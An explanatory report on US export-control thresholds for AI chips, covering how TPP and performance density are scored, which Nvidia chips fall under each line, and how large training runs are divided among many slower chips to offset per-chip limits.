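# Hardware performance thresholds for AI chips, and how larger numbers of slower chips can offset them

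## What chip thresholds limit and what they leave free

Hardware performance thresholds for AI chips are numerical limits in export law. A company needs government permission to ship a chip above the limit to certain countries, but usually not to ship one below it. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the limits, introduced them in October 2022, chiefly to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models.

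The thresholds apply to each chip individually, but developers of large AI models connect thousands of chips in a network and care about their combined computing power. A buyer who cannot get the fastest chips can therefore try to make up the difference with a larger number of slower ones. How well that works depends on the chips, the network between them and the workload.

### What an AI chip does

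Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw 3D graphics in games. Drawing a picture means doing the same small calculation for many pixels at once, and neural networks need something similar. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the core of AI computing is multiplying matrices and vectors. Each elementary step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which engineers count as two operations. In 2017 Nvidia added special units called Tensor Cores, each of which performed 64 of these steps in a single tick of the chip's clock. Later versions perform more.

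Four quantities largely determine how much work a group of such chips can do. One is the arithmetic rate, the number of operations a chip can perform per second, usually given in trillions. It depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, and halving the bits, say from 16 to 8, usually doubles the rate. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without the bit length, and the score in the US rules, total processing performance (TPP), multiplies the rate by the bit length.

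Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its attached memory. A chip with a very high arithmetic rate may spend much of its time waiting for data, and this problem has grown over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025, 16-bit arithmetic rates doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. Designers reduce the wait with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory packaged right beside the processor.

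Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, in gigabytes per second. It matters when a job is too big for one chip, because the chips then have to exchange partial results before the work can continue.

The number of chips is the odd one out, since it is a fact about the buyer. No specification sheet lists it.

### The identity for total computation

These quantities come together in a simple piece of arithmetic:

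total computation = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak rate that chips actually achieve, and it is always below 100%. Manufacturers' published peak rates are theoretical maximums, and Del Sozzo and colleagues caution that real workloads may not reach them. Slow memory, slow links between chips, hardware failures and inefficient software all lower utilisation.

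In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Each chip peaks at 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations per second, and utilisation is 40%, so the total is roughly 10^25 operations. If every chip's peak rate were halved, the developer could reach the same total by using 20,000 chips, or by running 10,000 for 60 days. If the larger cluster were harder to keep busy and utilisation fell to 32%, the developer would need 25,000 chips to finish in 30 days.

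A threshold on arithmetic rate caps one factor in this product, the peak rate per chip. It does not limit the number of chips or the running time. A threshold on interconnect or memory bandwidth does not cap the peak rate, and it reduces the product only as far as slower data movement lowers utilisation, which depends a good deal on how engineers arrange the work.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's B300, the highest-scoring chip in their data, with the H20, the best that Nvidia could export under the thresholds of January 2025. The B300's TPP was 23.6 times as high, so at equal utilisation a developer would need about 24 H20s to replace each B300. Because an H20 costs far less, the B300's TPP per dollar of purchase price was only 5.16 times as high. The H20s would therefore cost about five times as much as the B300s they replace, excluding the electricity, networking and buildings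 that the extra chips require. The comparison also scores each chip at its most favourable precision, which may not be the one a given job uses.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University suggests that US officials revised the rules in October 2023 partly because they worried that Chinese companies could train large models on greater numbers of lower-performing chips. Companies cannot avoid the thresholds by putting several weaker chips on one circuit board, because BIS scores all the chips on a board together. The thresholds do not, however, count chips across separate boards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that chip export controls depend on stopping restricted parties from pooling weaker chips, but provide no means of doing so.

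### Training, inference and the reasons for control

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets the weights. Software runs examples through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats this many times. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. The two put different demands on hardware. A training run is a single job in which all the chips must repeatedly synchronize their updated weights, whereas inference consists of many separate requests that an operator can spread over separate groups of chips.

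Governments are interested in training computation for two different reasons. The United States wants to deny it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which introduced the chip thresholds, describes China's use of advanced computing for military decision-making, nuclear and hypersonic weapon design, and surveillance of citizens. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) makes the connection to training more directly, stating that advanced chips train advanced AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems.

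The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The hypothetical cluster above would exceed that threshold in about a month.

Ansari gives the standard argument for regulating computation rather than data, algorithms or finished models, which is that computation is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because large training runs need physical facilities that draw a lot of power, excludable because a government can restrict access to advanced chips, and quantifiable because operations can be counted and serve as a rough proxy for what a model can do. An algorithm has none of these properties to the same degree, since anyone can copy it and nobody can see it from outside the building.

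Computation is a rough proxy for capability, though, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ansari counts these gains among the main threats to governing AI through computation. Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. The computation behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that only the largest training runs exceed today will cover much more ordinary runs in a few years. Under both the EU's law and the American reporting order of 2023, regulators depended on figures that developers reported themselves and had no independent technical means of checking them. An export threshold on chips partly avoids this problem, since a laboratory can test a chip before it leaves the country, but a chip's performance is less directly related to what governments worry about.

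### Licences, control lists and presumptions

An export licence is official permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the government to keep a list of controlled items, require licences to export them and forbid unauthorised exports. Each entry on BIS's list, the Commerce Control List, has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them. The chip entry defines what it covers by performance, not product name, so a new chip's specifications determine whether it is covered, with no further decision by BIS.

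Listed chips are not automatically banned from export. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on where the chip is going and who will own or use it. In CSET's analysis of the October 2023 rules, an application to send Nvidia's H100 to China would probably fail, as would one for a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. A French cloud company's Saudi subsidiary would probably get its chips, while officials would review an application for a German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent case by case.

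These outcomes reflect different review policies. Officials refuse an application under a presumption of denial unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it, and the default is reversed under a presumption of approval. Case-by-case review has no stated default. A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control by changing the review policy, without moving the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened a control this way in January 2026. It kept Nvidia's H200 and similar chips on the control list, but moved applications to export them from the United States to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

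US licensing also covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. Under a foreign direct product rule, it covers chips that foreign factories make with US equipment. Without that rule, the thresholds would have little force, because a company could have the same chip made abroad and ship it from there.

### Three places to put a limit

A government can restrict computing power by setting limits on individual chips, on clusters or data centres, or on the tools and memory that manufacturers use to make chips.

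The chip is the easiest of these to inspect because a regulator can compare its specification with a threshold without knowing what the buyer already owns. That also means a chip threshold does not limit how many chips a buyer can accumulate.

A limit on a cluster or data centre applies to the combined performance of its chips. BIS has had one since October 2022, a control on certain items destined for supercomputers in China. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was milder, requiring cloud providers to report clusters with fast networking between the machines and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of the hypothetical chips above. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The newest limit of this kind, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), counts the aggregate TPP that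 a data centre provides to companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries. A limit on aggregate TPP caps the product of chip numbers and peak rate in the identity, but not utilisation or time.

Such a limit also addresses a gap in chip thresholds. A company can use chips without importing them by renting capacity in a data centre abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity as a service did not count as an export. The drawback is that the regulator and the seller must now find out who is using a data centre's chips, possibly years after the sale.

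BIS also tried to set limits for whole countries. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would have favoured applications from many countries only up to a cap for each. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

A threshold on exported chips does not cover chips that a country designs and makes itself, so the United States also restricts chipmaking equipment, such as the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. If these controls work, they limit both how many chips Chinese factories can make and how well each one performs. Contract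 manufacturers outside China are another possible source of chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for the factories and packaging companies that make chips to other firms' designs.

### The main US rules by date

| Issued or published | Main change | Source |
|---|---|---|
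| 7 October 2022 | New list entry 3A090 for AI chips, with a licence requirement for China; controls on supercomputer uses and chipmaking tools | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 October 2023 | Interconnect criterion removed, performance density (TPP per unit of chip area) added; licence requirement extended to 43 more countries | CSET |
| 2 December 2024 | New controls on HBM and further chipmaking tools | Covington |
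| 13 and 16 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing; separate due-diligence rule for chip factories and packagers | Mondaq; Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China and Macau | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirement tied to the aggregate TPP that data centres provide to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries; most of the AI Diffusion Rule rescinded | Morrison Foerster |

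## How a chip's performance is scored for export control

Since October 2023, whether a chip falls under ECCN 3A090 has depended on its total processing performance (TPP), its performance density, and a judgement about whether the manufacturer designed or marketed it for data centres. Outsiders can calculate both numbers from a chip's specifications with simple arithmetic to check how close it comes to a limit, and several Nvidia chips come very close.

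### Total processing performance

The rule text, Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), defines the score like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this figure because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so an exporter can usually multiply the rate on the datasheet by the bit length. If the chip multiplies numbers of different bit lengths, the exporter uses the longer one. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

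The rule's own example describes two chips that score exactly 4,800, the rule's main threshold. One performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers (600 × 8), and the other performs 300 trillion per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers (300 × 16).

Most AI chips work at several bit lengths, and the highest resulting score counts. The fastest version of Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a score of about 15,830. At 64 bits, which much scientific computing needs, its peak of 67 trillion gives a score of only about 4,290. If exporters could choose the bit length used for scoring, they could keep the H100's score below the 4,800 threshold.

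The formula uses a chip's processing speed on dense matrices. Nvidia's recent chips can run about twice as fast when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and its brochures often feature this "sparse" speed. Using it in the formula gives a score about twice as high as it should be.

The rate is also the highest the manufacturer claims, and no one has to have measured it. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia's figures assume a boosted clock speed that a chip can hold only for a limited time before it gets too hot. That probably matters more for predicting how much work a chip will do than for ranking chips, since the score is a theoretical maximum for all of them. However, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires independent testing in the United States to verify the specifications of H200-class chips for export to China.

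An earlier version of the score, from October 2022, multiplied bit length by TOPS (trillions of operations per second). Companies complained that neither the rule nor the industry had a consistent definition of an operation. BIS agreed and, with help from its technical advisory committee, based the new score on the multiply-accumulate step.

### The lines since October 2023

Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its logic dies that use non-planar transistors. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Non-planar transistors stand up from the surface instead of lying flat, and manufacturers typically use them in processes of about 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, a Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that the area includes on-chip caches but not separate memory stacks such as HBM.

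The two numbers define these lines for data-centre chips:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Needed for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence |
| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

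The notice procedure is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The seller tells BIS about the planned export, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review it and can refuse. The exception does not cover sales to military users.

3A090 does not cover a data-centre chip that scores below 1,600, whatever its density. To stay outside 3A090, a chip that scores between 1,600 and 2,400 must have a density under 3.2, and one that scores between 2,400 and 4,800 must have a density under 1.6.

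The rules are much looser for chips that the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Chips with a score below 4,800 are outside the entry at any density, and those at 4,800 or above qualify for the notice procedure. CSET expects officials and lawyers to consider whether a chip has data-centre features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and how its maker advertises it. The stated purpose of this exemption was to keep the new thresholds from covering more and more ordinary chips as technology improves.

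### Scores of individual chips

The table below applies the formula to dense 8-bit rates and die areas from Nvidia's specifications. The RTX 4090D's rate is the RTX 4090's rate scaled by the ratio of their working cores, assuming the same clock speed.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density | Position under the 2023 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
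| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Full licence |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Full licence |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside 3A090 |
| L20 | 239 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Outside 3A090 |
| L2 | 193 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Outside 3A090 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 661 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Advance notice |
| RTX 4090D (gaming) | 588 | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 |

Nvidia cut down existing designs to make the H20, L20, L2 and RTX 4090D, and each one fits a particular gap in the rules. The H20 scores 1.3% below 2,400. At 2,400, its density of about 2.9 would have put it in paragraph b.1. The L20 scores about 2% below 1,947, the score at which its density would reach 3.2 on the same die. The L2 is too dense for either gap above 1,600, so its score is 3.5% below 1,600.

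The RTX 4090D scores 1.9% below the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia disabled about 11% of the RTX 4090's cores to make it, though disabling a little over 9% would have been enough. Its performance density of 7.7 would require a full licence if it were a data-centre chip. The L20, a data-centre card, uses the same die design, so the same die can score up to 4,800 in a gaming card but only 1,947 in a data-centre card before the seller must notify BIS.

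### Chips that share a circuit board

US export rules count chips on one circuit board together because they define "integrated circuit" to include several separately packaged chips bonded to the same board. CSET explains that exporters must calculate both TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including the board. Two H20 processors bonded to one board would have a combined TPP of 4,736 and require advance notice, while three would have a combined TPP of 7,104 and require a full licence. The density would stay at 2.9 because each extra processor adds area as well as performance.

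Performance is added up within a board but not across boards. In answer to a comment on the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip, unlike adjusted peak performance, an older measure for general-purpose computers that adds up performance across many chips. ECCN 4A090 covers a computer because of a chip inside it, regardless of the computer's total performance. A server with eight H20s, each on its own plug-in board, therefore offers almost 19,000 TPP without containing any chip that 3A090 covers.

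A chip's score can also change before it reaches the customer. Manufacturers often disable parts of a chip during testing and packaging, so a bare die may score higher than the finished product. When a package holds several dies, each die scores lower than the whole package.

### Why BIS added density

The 2022 thresholds had no density criterion. BIS said it later added one to prevent technical workarounds, such as buyers "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would be as powerful as restricted chips.

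Splitting a chip into smaller ones lowers the score of each but not its density, so the density criterion makes it harder to avoid control this way. If an A100 were split into two equal chips, each would score 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0, so paragraph a.2 would cover it. An H100 split into four equal chips would come in under a plain 4,800 threshold. With the density criterion, it would have to be split into ten, because nine equal chips would each score 1,759, still above the 1,600 cutoff.

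An 811 mm² die with a performance density of 5.92 scores 4,800, and the A100 and H100 dies are both about that size. In effect, paragraph a.2 scales the 4,800 threshold for a full-sized die in proportion to the area of smaller dies, down to a score of 1,600.

CSET points out that if BIS had lowered the TPP threshold to 1,600 for all chips, it would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which officials did not want to control. For example, Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 815 mm², so its density is only 2.5 and it remains outside the entry. For chips that run at full capacity, density is a reasonable indication of how modern the design and manufacturing are.

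### What density misses

Density is a poor indicator for chips that do not run at full capacity. The H20 and the H100 have the same die area and come from the same generation of design and manufacturing, yet the H20's density is less than a sixth of the H100's, mostly because Nvidia has disabled circuitry that still counts toward the area. Chipmakers normally switch off some cores even without export rules. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the full H100 design has 18,432 cores of one common type, while the products based on it have 16,896 or 14,592, partly because spare cores let Nvidia sell dies with small defects. A compliant chip has far more of its circuitry disabled, so the manufacturer uses a whole advanced die to get a fraction of the arithmetic performance.

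A designer could also lower performance density by adding silicon. All non-planar logic area counts, including caches, so a package could include extra dies that do little arithmetic. This quickly becomes expensive, because a data-centre chip that scores just under 4,800 needs about 3,000 mm² of logic, almost as much as four H100 dies, to get its density below 1.6.

The definition of applicable area excludes dies made with older, flat transistors. A chip made entirely of such dies has an applicable area of zero, so its density is undefined. The 4,800 TPP threshold would still apply, but it is unclear how the density thresholds could. This gap probably matters little in practice, because older processes need much more silicon and electricity for the same arithmetic. In a package that mixes old and new dies, processing units on the old dies add to TPP but not to area, making the calculated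 density too high.

Neither number includes memory bandwidth, which is a large part of the H20's appeal.

### How many compliant chips replace one

Dividing a restricted chip's score by a threshold gives the number of chips just under that threshold that would match the restricted chip's peak arithmetic performance. Matching one H100 takes 3.3 chips at the 4,800 threshold or about 10 at the 1,600 threshold.

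TPP scores rise as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of Nvidia's B300, from 2025, at 3.54 times that of the H200. The H200 has the same arithmetic rate as the H100, which implies a score of about 56,000 for the B300.

| Replacement chip | To match one A100 (2020) | To match one H100 (2022) | To match one B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 4,800 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Just under 2,400 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 23.3 |
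| H20 (2,368) | 2.1 | 6.7 | 23.6 |
| Just under 1,600 | 3.1 | 9.9 | 35.0 |

These figures assume equal utilisation, which favours the slower chips. The top row also applies only to gaming chips and to data-centre chips with a very large die area.

Density limits can also increase the amount of silicon needed to match a controlled chip. Matching one H100 with uncontrolled data-centre chips that score from 1,600 to 2,400 takes at least 4,950 mm² of logic, about six times the H100's own area. With chips that score from 2,400 to 4,800, it takes twelve times the H100's area. Chips that score below 1,600 don't require this extra area. Ten small chips as dense as the H100 could match it with roughly the same total area, but they would be harder to package, connect and program than a single chip.

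The thresholds did not change between the A100 and the B300, but the number of compliant chips needed to match the best available one grew about elevenfold. A fixed threshold therefore becomes stricter relative to the best chips without any action by BIS. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the thresholds in force in 2025 held exportable chips to a level that Nvidia had surpassed in 2020. If the arithmetic rates of Nvidia's chips keep growing at their past pace, the number of compliant chips needed to match the best one will double roughly every year and a half.

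The tightening is only relative, though. A buyer limited to H20s can still do as much computation with each chip as before, and better algorithms achieve more with the same computation. A government can also undo years of tightening at once by licensing a better chip. A buyer needs 3.5 H200s to match a B300, compared with almost 24 H20s.

The rules still use TPP even as their focus has moved to data centres. The November 2026 rule on remote access identifies chips by their 3A090 and 4A090 classifications, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Its limit is 12 million aggregate TPP. TechCrunch equated this to about 750 H100s or H200s, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, consistent with the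 score calculated above.

### Whether the score is fair across number formats

Until 2006, the United States scored computers with a formula called composite theoretical performance. It included operations on short numbers, which cheap microprocessors could by then do quickly for multimedia. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that this overstated the scientific capability of such systems by as much as a factor of two. The government replaced the formula with adjusted peak performance. Operations on short numbers do matter for AI, since much of the work uses 16 bits or fewer.

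Multiplying by the bit length removes much of the distortion that can come from comparing speeds at different bit lengths. Nvidia has claimed a thousandfold gain in AI computing between 2016 and 2024, from 19 trillion operations per second on one chip to 20,000 trillion on another. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second for sparse 4-bit numbers. In TPP, the older chip scores 304 and the newer one, at its dense rate, scores about 40,000, which is a gain of about 130-fold.

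Multiplying the rate by the bit length gives a chip the same score in every format only if halving the bit length doubles the rate. That holds for the H100 between 16 and 8 bits, but not for the B300 between 8 and 4. The B300 performs about 4,500 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits and about 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, so it scores 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. The higher score counts, even if the buyer never uses 4-bit numbers.

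The number of H20s needed to match one B300 therefore depends on the job. It is about 15 for 8-bit work and about 47 for 4-bit work, because chips of the H20's generation have no 4-bit units and run such work at their 8-bit rate. The TPP ratio of almost 24 is a fairly arbitrary compromise between the two. It understates the B300's advantage in running models that still work well with 4-bit numbers and overstates it in training runs that need 8 or 16 bits.

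Using the highest score also gives designers an odd incentive. A chip that scores 2,300 at 8 bits and runs three times as fast at 4 bits would have an official score of 3,450. A designer trying to stay below 2,400 would do better to leave out the 4-bit units, even if they cost almost nothing to include.

### Gaming cards and general-purpose processors

A threshold based on arithmetic performance also covers some chips that people buy for purposes other than AI. The RTX 4090 is a consumer graphics card, but its score of 5,285 is higher than the A100's. Under the 2023 rule, a seller had to notify BIS before sending one to China, but not before sending one to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam or Britain. Some control is arguably justified because about three RTX 4090s match an H100 in peak arithmetic performance. But RTX 4090s are much harder to combine into a large training cluster,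 which is roughly why BIS set lighter rules for gaming chips.

Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software, seem to have come under 3A090 by accident. Its list of example chips includes graphics processors and many specialised types but not CPUs, while a neighbouring entry for much weaker chips does list them. CSET infers that BIS either did not intend to control CPUs or did not expect them to reach the thresholds for some years. But 3A090 applies to any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit that meets the thresholds, and CPU designers have been adding circuits for matrix arithmetic.

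CSET later analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found that Tesla's D1 chip and three models of Tachyum's Prodigy processor might need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors appeared to need advance notice.

Scoring a CPU takes more judgement than scoring an AI chip, because manufacturers rarely publish the rate that the formula needs. CSET estimated it by multiplying the operations per core in each clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. But CPUs have a base speed and a faster boost speed, and BIS had not said which to use. The choice can determine whether the control entry covers a CPU. A hypothetical 64-core processor with 1,500 mm² of logic, performing 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle, scores about 3,040 at a boost speed of 2.9 gigahertz and would need advance notice. At a base speed of 1.9 gigahertz it scores about 1,990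 and, with a density of 1.3, falls outside the entry. CSET used the boost speed for all cores where it could find one, which seems closer to the rule's instruction to take the theoretical maximum.

Exempting CPUs could let China import more of them for inference and keep more of its scarce AI chips for training. Cloud companies already run inference on CPUs. Alibaba Cloud has advertised Intel's Xeons for this, and the South Korean company Naver has moved some applications to them from Nvidia's chips. Continuing to control CPU exports also has drawbacks. American designers could probably get below the thresholds by disabling the matrix circuits, and Chinese customers who expect further restrictions may switch to domestic processors. That could hurt Intel, which earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China.

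Enforcement is also weaker for CPUs. Under the 2023 guidance, a chip factory should look more closely at any customer design that has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Few CPUs use HBM, so a CPU design could exceed the performance thresholds without prompting that closer look.

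## How one training run is divided among many slower chips

The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so a cluster of 10,000 running for 90 days at 40% utilisation performs about 3 × 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H20 peaks at 148 trillion, so a developer would need about 67,000 H20s to do the same work in the same time at equal utilisation.

Many slower chips may not achieve the same utilisation as fewer fast ones, because each extra chip needs its own piece of the work, has to exchange results with other chips and may break down during the run. How much utilisation is lost depends largely on how engineers divide the run.

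### One step of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and pass each token through a stack of layers. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the layers, then work backward from the error to compute the gradient, a set of numbers used to adjust every parameter. The next step uses the adjusted parameters, so it cannot start until the adjustment is complete.

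In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) count about six operations per parameter per token. They take a recommended ratio of roughly 20 tokens per parameter from the Chinchilla scaling law, a fitted relation between model size, data and performance. By those figures, 3 × 10^25 operations will train a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens.

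If each batch contains 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 17 million tokens, the run takes about 600,000 steps of 13 seconds each, whether the cluster has 10,000 H100s or 67,000 H20s at the same utilisation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its 405-billion-parameter model, gives the same batch size for the later part of training.

### Data parallelism

In data parallelism, the cluster holds many copies of the model, called replicas, and each replica processes a different share of the batch. A replica may run on one chip or thousands. Once per step, the replicas add up their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment to their weights.

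The usual way to add them up is a ring all-reduce. N chips, one from each replica, form a ring, and each cuts its gradient into N pieces. For N − 1 rounds, every chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. By then each chip holds the finished total for one piece, and another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces to everyone. This gives:

data sent per chip = 2 × (N − 1)/N × size of the gradient

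time ≈ data sent per chip ÷ bandwidth

The factor in front approaches 2 as N grows, so a chip sends almost the same amount in a ring of 500 as in a ring of 50. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this is the least traffic possible when the chips add the values themselves, although switches that do the adding can roughly halve it. The number of rounds keeps growing with N, however, and each round takes some minimum time. With 500 replicas and 30 microseconds per round, the rounds add up to about 0.03 seconds each time the procedure runs.

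This exchange happens only once per step, and much of it can overlap with the backward calculation, so data parallelism tolerates slow and distant links better than the other methods. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta test that spread 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each over four buildings. Methods that exchange gradients only every few hundred steps tolerate even slower and more distant links.

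### Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer. Eight chips might each hold an eighth of a matrix and calculate part of the result for the same tokens. They must then combine their parts with an all-reduce before continuing. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, this happens about four times per layer, so engineers usually keep a tensor-parallel group inside one server, where the links are fastest. Meta used groups of eight for Llama 3.

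Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. The chips send only the values for each token that leave one station, or stage, and enter the next, which is little data. The cost is idle time. If the whole batch moved through as one block, only one stage would be working at any moment, so engineers cut each replica's share of the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the line. With p stages and m microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

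idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the chips are idle 48% of the time. Engineers can reduce this idle time by interleaving, where each chip holds several separate slices of the model and every microbatch passes through each chip several times. Interleaving requires at least as many microbatches as stages. A newer schedule removes nearly all the idle time but needs almost twice as many microbatches as stages.

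Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks, or experts, of which each token uses only a few. Different chips hold different experts, so each token's values travel to the right chips and back in every such layer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, on 2,048 H800s, which have reduced interconnect bandwidth. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates that when the finished model is running, sending 32 tokens per chip to their experts and back takes about 121 microseconds per layer over 50 GB/s links, but 7 microseconds over 900 GB/s links.

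| Method | What it splits | What the chips send | How often | Usual links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients | Once per step | Between servers or buildings |
| Tensor | Matrices within a layer | Partial results for each token | Several times per layer | Inside a server |
| Pipeline | The stack of layers | Each token's values between stages | At each stage boundary, forward and backward | Between servers |
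| Expert | The experts within a layer | Each token's values, to its experts and back | In every expert layer, forward and backward | Inside and between servers |

Large runs combine several of these methods because each one creates more traffic the more it is used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that for big enough clusters, it is best to increase the use of all the methods together.

### How long a step takes

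A simple model of a step adds three terms:

step time = computation time + pipeline idle time + communication time not hidden behind computation

For the 500-billion-parameter example, suppose that 128 chips hold each replica, with eight-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages. The model has 128 layers and passes about 18,000 numbers per token from each layer to the next, at two bytes per number. Links run at 450 GB/s in each direction inside a server and 50 GB/s outside it. Suppose also that the H20s' links are as fast as the H100s', which is reasonable because the rules no longer capped interconnect bandwidth when Nvidia sold the H20.

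| Per step | 10,000 H100s | 67,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas | 78 | 522 |
| Sequences per replica | 26 | 4 |
| Data-parallel traffic per chip | 16 GB (0.3 s) | 16 GB (0.3 s) |
| Tensor-parallel traffic per chip | 430 GB (1.0 s) | 65 GB (0.1 s) |
| Pipeline traffic per chip | 2 GB (0.04 s) | 0.3 GB (under 0.01 s) |
| Idle share, simplest pipeline schedule | 37% | 79% |

Communication takes up a small part of a 13-second step on either cluster, and a smaller part on the H20s, because each H20 handles fewer tokens than an H100 but has the same links to send them over. Only the gradient traffic per chip stays the same, since each chip still holds the same share of the model. Communication for tensor parallelism would take much longer between servers. At 50 GB/s, the H100s' 430 GB would take almost 9 seconds.

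Real training steps also lose time to things this kind of formula omits. *MLSYSIM* (2026) checks an analytical model of training time against Llama 3, and has to include an efficiency factor of 42% to cover imperfect software, slow chips, uneven workloads, pauses to save the model and overheating. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for those runs, so the factor, rather than the communication formula, accounts for nearly all the shortfall from peak performance. Arithmetic like the table's can therefore show whether communication will be a problem, but it cannot predict utilisation on its own.

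The last row of the table shows a disadvantage for the H20 cluster, which has only four microbatches per replica, too few for interleaving to help. With 26 microbatches for 16 stages, the H100 cluster can use eightfold interleaving to cut its idle share to about 7%.

### Splitting one batch among more chips

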